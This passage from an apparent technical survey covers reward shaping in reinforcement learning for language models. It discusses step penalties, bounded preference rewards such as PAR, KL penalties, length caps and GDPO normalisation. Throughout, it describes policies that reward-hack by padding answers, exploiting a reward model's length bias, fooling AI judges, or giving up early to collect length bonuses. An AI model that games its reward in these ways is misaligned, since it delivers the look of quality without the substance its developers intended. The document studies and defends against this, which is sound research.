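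Xie and colleagues observed this behaviour when they made the penalty too large. Answers grew longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell because the policy wrote long series of simple, correct steps. They tried several penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, always with a weight of 2 on the correct answer. The averages below come from the individual scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

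| Penalty for a wrong step | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.8 |
| 0.1 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 26.2 |

A moderate penalty raised performance by about 1.4 points, and a penalty of 5 lowered it by 2.6. Like Clip, CAPO needs a weight large enough to guide the policy but small enough not to override the primary reward.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of CAPO averaged 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 31.2% for GRPO. This is a much larger gain than Clip and Delta achieved, but the baseline was weak, because GRPO had added nothing to the 31.3% the model had already reached through supervised training on worked solutions. On the two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the best versions of CAPO scored about two points higher than GRPO.

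### Cliff

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced step-by-step judgement to finding the first mistake. They argue that judging the later steps that build on that mistake adds little information.

Cliff uses a second model as a teacher. The teacher tries to solve the problem itself, and if it fails, training uses ordinary GRPO for that problem. If it succeeds, the teacher compares each of the policy's solutions with its own and marks the first mistake in each incorrect one. In a check against human annotators, teachers that had a correct reference solution were right more than 90% of the time about whether an answer was correct. On average, the best teacher marked the first mistake about one sentence away from where the annotators did, and two weaker teachers were three to four sentences off.

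Let A_cor and A_inc be the advantages that GRPO would give to correct and incorrect answers. Cliff assigns

- A_cor − b to every token of a correct answer,
- λ·A_cor − b to tokens before the first mistake in an incorrect answer,
- A_inc − b to tokens from the mistake onwards.

The weight λ sets how much credit the sound part of a failed answer gets, and b is the average over all tokens, so the final advantages average zero.

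For example, if one of four equally long answers is correct and the others each make their first mistake halfway through, GRPO gives 1.73 to the correct answer and −0.58 to every token of the incorrect ones. With λ = 0, b is 0.22, so Cliff gives 1.52 to the correct answer, −0.22 to the correct first halves of the other answers and −0.79 to their second halves. The policy still learns to avoid the incorrect answers, but their correct first halves lose much less probability than under GRPO.

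A policy could try to exploit this by padding an answer before its first mistake. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out:

- A correct answer must always have a higher total advantage than an incorrect one. It is enough that λ is smaller than the average length of a correct answer divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their runs.
- An incorrect answer must not be able to raise its total advantage by extending its sound part. This requires λ·A_cor − b ≤ 0, and since b was only about 0.05, λ has to be close to zero.

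Han and colleagues therefore set λ = 0. Their analysis covers the case where b is positive. If correct answers are so short that b becomes negative, tokens before a mistake get a small positive advantage even with λ = 0, and the model is again rewarded for lengthening the part before the mistake. They set this case aside because such a group favours shorter answers overall.

Cliff also counts any answer that reaches the maximum length as entirely wrong. Such an answer may contain no mistake, so the teacher could otherwise treat all of it as sound, which would reward the model for never finishing.

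The effect of λ appeared in training as well. These are results for Qwen3-4B with the strongest teacher.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68 | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.66 | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.67 | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 63.98 | 1,959 |

With λ = 1, answers were 53% longer than under GRPO, and accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with λ = 0. Accuracy was still higher than under GRPO, so even a badly set auxiliary signal did more good than harm in this case.

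Part of Cliff's gain could have come from having a strong teacher, so Han and colleagues also tested having the teacher judge whole answers without marking the first mistake. This version scored 62.37% on mathematics, so most of the gain there came from splitting the answers. The split mattered less in programming, where Phi-4-mini with the strongest teacher scored 24.93% on coding benchmarks with Cliff and 24.94% with whole-answer judging.

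Cliff also depends on checking that the teacher has solved the problem. Without this check, results with the strongest teacher were almost as good, but Phi-4-mini trained with the weakest teacher fell to 48.30% on mathematics, below the 49.78% it reached with GRPO.

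## Bounding a learned preference reward

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether travel advice is useful or a summary is clear. For tasks like advice and summaries, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its score as the main reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This primary reward is itself a proxy for the designers' goal of producing answers that people judge to be good. If a limit stops it from growing, the reward has no other accurate term to guide the policy.

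### How the score can rise while quality falls

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the sigmoid from the first section. People then prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time.

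In a learned preference reward, only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so a score of 5 may be high on one prompt and low on another. This is a problem for any method that limits the reward at a fixed value.

Reward models also learn to reward features that only correlate with quality, such as length. In the test data of *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of overlong answers, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. A standard reward model matched their preference in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than chance. A policy can raise its score from such a model by adding text, whether or not the text helps.

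Fu and colleagues give examples of what happens when training continues. When a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy produced a string of grand technical phrases with almost no meaning. Another policy was asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare, and it praised the beaches at length without comparing any prices.

They also checked how reliable high scores are. For each policy, they compared the reward model's estimate of the chance that an answer beats a reference answer with how often an outside AI judge preferred the policy's answer. The two rose together up to an estimate of about 0.8, which corresponds to scoring 1.4 points above the reference. Above that, the estimate was a much poorer guide to quality.

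### What very large rewards do to the critic

High scores also cause a problem for PPO's critic, which learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions. An error of 10 points counts 100 times as much as an error of 1, and the critic has more trouble fitting rewards that spread over a wide range. Its errors make the advantages noisy, so the policy takes large steps in poor directions. The DQN agents in the Atari section had similar trouble with large game scores.

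The two problems look different in training. In one run, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with PPO on dialogue preferences. Between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps, the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, as one would expect from reward hacking. After about 2,600 steps, the proxy reward collapsed as well and the win rate dropped to zero. Reward hacking alone cannot explain the collapse, because a policy that exploits its reward should keep earning a high proxy reward. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same two stages. Both models remained stable when the researchers bounded the reward.

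Fu and colleagues support this account with a theorem. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Their main comparison used a γ of 0.999, which allows a variance of one million, so the theorem gives little practical assurance. A simpler and better argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of an answer has a variance of at most 0.25, whatever the policy writes, and only the KL deductions can add to it.

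### Fixed clipping

*ODIN* tested whether ordinary settings of the training algorithm could keep a policy from exploiting length. The policy was Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model. The win score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts, so 50 means the policy won as often as it lost. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, *ODIN* compared scores only at similar average lengths.

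The reward was clipped to the range from −c to c before the KL penalty was subtracted. In PPO experiments with c = 2, c = 4 and no clipping, a suitable threshold raised the win score at lengths close to the starting model's average of 220 tokens. Clipping also helped with ReMax, an algorithm that has no critic and uses the reward of the policy's greedy answer as the baseline, so stabilising a critic cannot be the only benefit of clipping.

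The tightest clipping threshold, c = 1, hindered learning with ReMax because answers that scored above 1 got no extra reward. The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary, so ordinary answers to some prompts may already score 1.5. Clipping at 1 gives all of those answers the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

A stronger KL penalty had a clearer drawback. It limited the growth in length, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered the win score. Once the researchers clipped the reward, the weight of the KL penalty made little difference at lengths near the starting model's. The two defences seem to overlap, since both reduce what a policy can gain by moving far from the starting model to reach extreme scores.

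PPO's ratio clipping also helped a little. Without reward clipping, a tighter ratio limit improved the best scores by around 2.5 points. With reward clipping, tighter limits were not consistently better, since 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. *ODIN* concludes that these settings can help but that there is no simple rule for choosing them. It proposes training a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and using only the quality output in reinforcement learning.

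### Scoring an answer against a reference

A limit can avoid the arbitrary zero point if it applies to the difference between an answer's reward and that of a reference answer. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived one such limit from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want the policy to match the starting model's distribution of answers, conditional on the answer being good.

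The derivation uses a known result about training with a KL penalty. For a reward u and a KL weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref · exp(u/β),

where π_ref is the starting model's probability for that answer. With β = 1, exp(u) has to equal the probability that the answer is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be

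u = log σ(r − r_ref).

For example, suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With the raw score as the reward and β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's odds against the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid reward, it multiplies them by about 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

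Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many KL weights. At every distance from the starting model, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward also used two shortcuts less: formatting answers as lists and telling the user to see a professional.

The transform used by Wang and colleagues subtracts a reference score from the raw score, then applies a log-sigmoid. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. When they used zero for all prompts instead, the transform did worse than the raw score. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

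Preference as Reward (PAR), Fu and colleagues' method, leaves out the logarithm, which gives the sigmoid reward from the first section. This reward equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats one from the starting model. By default, PAR averages it over ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well. The table shows how much each transform raises the reward for a one-point improvement in an answer's score, at different initial scores.

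| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The log-sigmoid and PAR transforms both add almost no reward when an already very high score rises further. When a poor answer's score rises, the log-sigmoid reward increases by nearly the full amount, while the PAR reward increases very little. The log-sigmoid therefore gives the policy more incentive to improve its worst answers, but its reward has no lower bound, so a very bad answer can still produce a value that is hard for the critic to predict.

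PAR's weak incentive on poor answers may matter less in practice, because training starts from the model that supplies the references. Most answers then begin near a lead of zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues tested this with a curve that is almost flat at zero and steepest at a lead of 3 points. The win rate rose more slowly at first, and reward hacking later appeared. A lead of 3 corresponds to an estimated preference of 95%, so this curve gave the strongest incentive well into the region where the reward model's estimates had become unreliable.

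### PAR against seven other methods

In the latest (2026) version of their paper, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven alternatives, using Gemma2-2B, PPO and about 33,000 training examples. The reward model scored the better answer higher in about 70% of test pairs.

Three of the rivals change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, Reg adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training, and the third is the two-output model from *ODIN*. The other four reshape the score. Two of them use its running mean μ and standard deviation s, either to standardise it as (r − μ)/s or to clip it to the range from μ − s to μ + s. Min-max rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores so far:

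(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min).

The last competing method is the log-sigmoid transform. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a dialogue benchmark scored from 0 to 10.

| Method | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00 | 4.56 | 899 |
| No shaping | 0.10 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
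| Clipping to μ ± s | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Standardising | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Reg | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Two-output reward model | 0.00 | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.67 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Min-max | 66.98 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

A full pass of training on this reward without a limit gave far worse results than no training, but with PAR it gave a clear improvement. The two-output reward model, designed to ignore length, led to the longest answers, so a defence that works with one dataset and policy may fail with another. The log-sigmoid transform did not fail in the same way. Its win rate was 53.79% without the length adjustment, and its MT-Bench score was higher than the starting model's.

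These figures describe the policies at the end of the pass, not at their best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. A developer could therefore get much of PAR's benefit by stopping an unshaped run at the right moment, but the rising proxy reward would not show when to stop. With PAR, the win rate stays high for longer and the reward levels off during this period, which gives the developer a usable signal to stop.

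Of the three methods with the highest win rates, min-max and WARM declined during a second pass through the data, while PAR remained fairly stable.

### Why the moving clip failed

Clipping failed completely, which is surprising because a simple fixed ceiling worked. When Fu and colleagues replaced the score with min(r, 5), and when they lowered the ceiling further, the proxy reward fell and the win rate improved. They don't explain the difference, but the formulas suggest that clipping failed because its range, μ ± s, follows the policy's own scores and so moves up as the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

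Suppose that on some prompt an honest answer scores 1.5 and a padded one scores 4, and that s stays at 1.

| Mean score μ | Clipping range | Honest answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 |

Padding has no advantage at first, but even genuine improvement raises the mean, which moves the clipping range up until the padded answer earns more. By the last row, the gap between the two answers is 2 points, almost as large as the 2.5 without clipping. A fixed ceiling of 1 would have kept them equal throughout. The moving range also doesn't protect the critic from large values, because the clipped values can grow for as long as the mean does.

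Standardising also follows the mean, so its failure fits this explanation. It failed even though it kept the rewards on a steady scale for the critic.

Min-max rescaling fits less well, since its range also moves, yet it held up for the first pass. The difference may be that its range can only widen. If the scores so far run from −5 to 5, an extra point adds 0.1 to the reward, but after one answer scores 15, an extra point adds only 0.05. The policy's incentive to raise its scores therefore weakens as it finds higher ones. It can still gain by exceeding the highest score so far, which is consistent with the decline in the second pass.

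The moving clip's narrow range could also account for some of the damage. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of them fall more than one standard deviation from the mean and are clipped, so a slightly poor answer can earn the same reward as a terrible one. Training again with μ and s fixed at their initial values could separate the two explanations, but Fu and colleagues do not report such a run.

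Part of the benefit of min-max and PAR may also come from the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL weight by 10. With Fu and colleagues' default KL weight of 0.005, methods that shrink the reward therefore made the penalty relatively stronger. PAR's curve has a slope of 0.25 at the reference score, so the weight of 0.005 acts there like a weight of 0.02 on the raw score. It acts like 0.05 when the score is 2 points above the reference, and like 0.28 at 4 points above. PAR therefore works much like a KL penalty that gets stronger as the score rises.

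Even without shaping, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the log-sigmoid transform from that of a stronger penalty by comparing policies at equal distances from the starting model, and the transform still performed better.

### GRPO and the choice of judge

Bounding the reward made less difference under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the unshaped run's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate still declined, but less, ending near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, neither run showed lasting reward hacking, and the unshaped run had a slightly higher win rate than the PAR run, 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their view that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which GRPO does not have.

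GRPO's normalisation is another possible explanation. Suppose four answers score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. PAR gives them almost equal rewards, from 0.953 to 0.998. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only about 0.018, and the advantages become −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. The highest-scoring answer still gets a large advantage, though smaller than the 1.34 it would get from the raw scores. The KL penalty doesn't gain weight either, because GRPO keeps it outside the reward and therefore doesn't normalise it.

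Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a much simpler method that trains directly on the preference pairs and needs no reward model, did better than both on Llama-3.1-8B, with a win rate of about 0.74. However, PPO with PAR beat DPO on Gemma2-2B.

DeepSeek-V3 was the only AI judge in the comparison of PAR with other methods. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano for the later experiments, and two of them also rated 200 of the comparisons it judged. They preferred the policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%, but each agreed with the judge on only about 75% of individual comparisons. All 200 came from PPO runs with PAR, so this check provides little evidence about how the methods rank. A quirk of the judge might explain the four-point gap between PAR and min-max, which is reported without error bars, but the gap between 0% and 70% is too large for that.

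### When a KL penalty helps and when it costs

The KL penalty raised the win rate for Fu and colleagues but lowered it in *ODIN*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty with three kinds of reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and their results help to explain the difference. They trained Qwen2.5 models with a variant of GRPO. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers for the preference reward and percentage accuracy on school-level problems for the other two.

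| Source of the reward | Model size | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Preference reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Preference reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| AI judge of mathematics answers | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| AI judge of mathematics answers | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Program that checks answer and format | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 |
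| Program that checks answer and format | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The penalty helped whenever a network supplied the reward, and it helped most where the policy had learned to fool the judge completely. When the checking program supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. This drop is an average over three runs with little spread, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Where the reward is accurate, moving away from the starting model is mostly progress, and the penalty slows it down.

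*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct errors in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues instead tried to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. They penalised the size of the gradient, which favours policies whose reward does not change sharply when the policy changes slightly. This did better than the KL penalty in all seven settings.

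### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some conditions a KL penalty cannot protect quality at all. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often the starting model produces answers with extremely large errors, and specifically on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of X exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

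When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can behave like the starting model almost all the time and, very rarely, write an answer with an enormous error. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where the starting model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed case, where it is e⁻ᵗ. In both, the new policy raises this chance to 10/t, which adds about 10 points to its average reward.

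| Starting chance of an error above t | t | New chance | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000 | 1% | about 10 |
| e⁻ᵗ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain 10 points of reward with an arbitrarily small KL distance, so no fixed penalty weight removes the incentive to exploit those errors. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so their average quality does not improve. When the errors are light-tailed, gaining more reward requires a larger KL distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but unbounded, loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

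Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models found mostly light ones. A search for token sequences with extreme scores in one of the models found a best sequence that scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer, and the starting model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL distance of 13 from the starting model.

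Heavy tails therefore probably did not ruin the unshaped policies of Fu and colleagues, which wrote bad answers nearly all the time rather than once in a thousand. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these failures occur because errors in the reward are not independent of quality. The length bias in *ODIN* is an example, because padding raises the error and also makes the answer worse.

Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer that appears one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a KL distance of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most about 0.012. The bound has to apply to each answer's reward, as it does in PAR. Kwa and colleagues show that passing the average reward through a sigmoid does not work, because one enormous error can still raise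 the average.

Bounding can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where rare large gains and losses make up much of the true result. Clipped rewards would give the agent no incentive to account for the size of those gains and losses. Clipping caused the same problem in Ms. Pac-Man.

A bound also does not stop a policy from reaching the top of the scale with bad answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies on scores from 0 to 9, given by smaller language models that did not reason first. Most policies eventually reached 9, while a stronger judge rated their answers lower and lower. Larger scoring models only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

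## Length rewards and length caps

Models rewarded only for correctness tend to write long answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025, *DLER*) found that the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 13,241 tokens per answer on AIME, a set of 30 hard problems from a US school competition. The model took 93 seconds per answer, while a version trained to be brief took 24. Designers therefore reward short answers or cap answer length.

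With a learned preference reward, a length term can also offset an error in the primary reward, the reward model's bias towards long answers. A program that checks mathematics answers has no such bias, so any accuracy the policy loses there is traded for shorter answers.

### How giving up can pay

Suppose a 10,000-token attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30% of the time, and a 500-token guess succeeds 2% of the time. The table shows the expected reward of each. The proportional penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and the limit is 4,000 tokens.

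| Rule | Long attempt | Short guess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Proportional penalty on every answer | −0.20 | −0.005 |
| Proportional penalty on correct answers only | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Hard cap: no reward beyond the limit | 0 | 0.02 |
| Bonus of 1 for any answer within the limit | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Bonus of 1 for correct answers within the limit | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The guess earns more reward than the long attempt under three of these rules. A length penalty on every answer subtracts more from the long attempt than the reward it can expect from being correct. Under a hard cap, the long attempt earns nothing and the guess earns almost nothing, so the policy gains mainly by finding a shorter solution. The bonus for any short answer is the most harmful because it gives the policy a full point for giving up.

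### Proportional penalties

*ODIN* tested a proportional length penalty on a learned preference reward r, using R = r − αL, where L is the number of tokens. It used a hand-tuned constant for α because the relationship between reward and length shifts as the policy changes. With both PPO and ReMax, the penalty improved the trade-off between win score and length, but less than removing length from the reward model did.

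*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on mathematics with several length terms in the reward to training on correctness alone. The linear penalty gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong answer 0. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained on 2,470 competition problems. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and the averages cover four benchmarks.

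| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 6,612 | 81.2 | 1,683 |
| Correctness only | 68.1 | 6,061 | 85.1 | 1,921 |
| Linear penalty | 64.6 | 4,747 | 76.1 | 421 |
| Hard cap of about 4,000 tokens | 66.7 | 4,590 | 83.2 | 1,138 |
| DDCA | 68.5 | 4,908 | 85.0 | 1,211 |

Compared with training on correctness alone, the linear penalty lowered the score by 3.5 points and the hard cap by 1.4. On a second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the drops were 4.2 and 0.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because the linear-penalty run used GRPO, while the correctness-only run used RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

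Peng and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty hurts even when it applies only to correct answers. One is that wrong answers distort the baseline. If n of G answers are correct and their average length is L̄, a correct answer of length L has an advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

(1 − n/G) − γ·(L − (n/G)·L̄).

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and the average length is 8,000 tokens, the formula compares each correct answer with a length of only 2,000 tokens, so a correct answer of average length counts as 6,000 tokens too long. The other reason is that hard problems need long solutions, so a fixed penalty penalizes them most and is too lenient on easy ones.

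These reasons only partly fit the results. The biggest loss was on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where answers shrank by more than three quarters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this better. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The division can also cancel the baseline problem. If all the correct answers are equally long, rewards of 0.6 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

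Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, compares the length of a correct answer only with those of other correct answers. It passes the difference through a sigmoid and multiplies the result by the share of answers that were correct. A problem with 2 correct answers out of 16 therefore gets an eighth of the length pressure of a problem with all 16 correct. DDCA used 19% fewer tokens than training on correctness alone, while average accuracy did not fall on the first model and fell by 0.3 points on the second.

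### Hard caps

Liu and colleagues used the simplest cap, giving zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, all 16 outputs for nearly half of the problems received zero reward, mostly because they were too long. The policy therefore learned mainly from easy problems it could already solve briefly. With ordinary GRPO, its AIME accuracy kept falling.

They argue that the training algorithm was more to blame than the cap. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group, improved AIME accuracy by about 3 points at the same length. They also raised the upper limit of PPO-style ratio clipping because it was blocking updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They replaced problems on which all 16 outputs earned the same reward.

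With these changes, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 55.62% on AIME, up from 55.40% before training, and used 3,230 tokens per answer, down from 13,241. Accuracy also rose on four other benchmarks. The improved algorithm made the choice of length penalty less important. Other penalties gave shorter answers or higher accuracy than the cap, but not both.

A stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, did lose accuracy on AIME with a 6,000-token cap. Its score fell from 66.40% to 63.54%, although it improved slightly on three other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model, which then scored 66.66% using about half as many tokens as before.

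These comparisons are with the models before training. Without a run that used the improved algorithm but no cap, they cannot show how much the cap reduced accuracy.

Tighter length limits usually reduce accuracy more. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% on 500 MATH problems with the tightest token budget, 87.6% with a budget of 5,120 tokens and 88.8% with 6,144. On olympiad problems, it scored 61.1%, 62.9% and 63.4% with the same three budgets.

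### Budgets that fit the problem

A single length limit suits few problems. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 3,000 problems, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. Giving every problem the same token budget left about 52% of them without a training signal. Setting each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced this to about 1%.

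Separate budgets gave a modest benefit in training. On AMC problems, the original model scored 81.3%, a model trained with a global penalty scored 80.3%, and the best version with separate budgets scored 83.0%. The global penalty shortened the reasoning by 5.9% and the separate budgets by 4.5%.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead varies the strength of the penalty. Correct answers close to the maximum length incur a smaller penalty on problems the model rarely solves, but wrong answers of that length always incur the full penalty. This still encourages short wrong answers on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a very long attempt would incur the full penalty 95% of the time, while a quick wrong answer would incur none.

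Another risk is that models keep their reasoning too short even when they have more tokens available. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening on complex problems after models had trained under rigid budgets. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between phases with and without a budget, and applies the budget only to problems where the model's average accuracy has passed a threshold. Toggle shortened the output of Kimi K2 Thinking by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

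*LACONIC* (2026) treats the length budget as a constraint and adjusts the penalty's weight during training until the average length stays near the budget. EIPO, the method for exploration bonuses, similarly adjusted its weight, but to protect the task reward. LACONIC's adjustment protects the length target, so accuracy falls if the two conflict.

### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same NVIDIA group, showed that GRPO's normalisation causes a further problem when a designer adds two rewards together. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within a length limit. The first answer earns nothing.

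If the second answer earns one of the rewards, the totals are (0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a sample standard deviation (which divides by the number of answers minus one) of 0.7071. The advantages are then −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2), with a mean of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1.4142, and the advantages are the same as before. An answer that is both short and correct therefore gets the same advantage as one that is only short.

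GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = w₁·(r₁ − mean r₁)/std r₁ + w₂·(r₂ − mean r₂)/std r₂.

For (0, 1), the two answers tie on one reward, so only the other contributes, and the advantages are ±0.7071. For (0, 2), both rewards contribute, and the advantages are ±1.4142. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Some runs without this step failed to converge.

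Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, giving them advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. In experiments on tool use, however, this did no better than ordinary GRPO.

GDPO can help with hard problems. Suppose that in a larger group of 16 answers, only one is correct, and it is too long.

| Answers | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
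| 1 long and correct | 1 | 0.85 | 2.78 |
| 8 short and wrong | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 7 long and wrong | 0 | −1.10 | −1.22 |

GRPO reinforces each of the eight short failures as strongly as the one success. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this happens because GRPO's advantage depends only on the weighted sum of an answer's rewards. GDPO gives the success almost four times as large an advantage as each short failure.

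This happens because correct answers were rarer than short ones in the group, and GDPO amplifies whichever reward is rarer. Early in training, the length reward may be the rarer one. If five of the 16 answers were correct but long, and the only short answer was wrong, GDPO would give the short answer 3.10 and each correct answer 1.19.

GDPO also leaves some reward combinations tied. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers that each earn only one reward, where two are rewarded for correctness and the third for length, and state that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, all three advantages are zero, because the normalised correctness rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the normalised length rewards are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15.

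Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed normalising each reward separately. They prove that, for uncorrelated rewards in large groups, a reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on the advantage. Normalising the rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

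They showed the effect by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example it returned a shortened English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to those of the original model 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

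### GDPO in mathematics training

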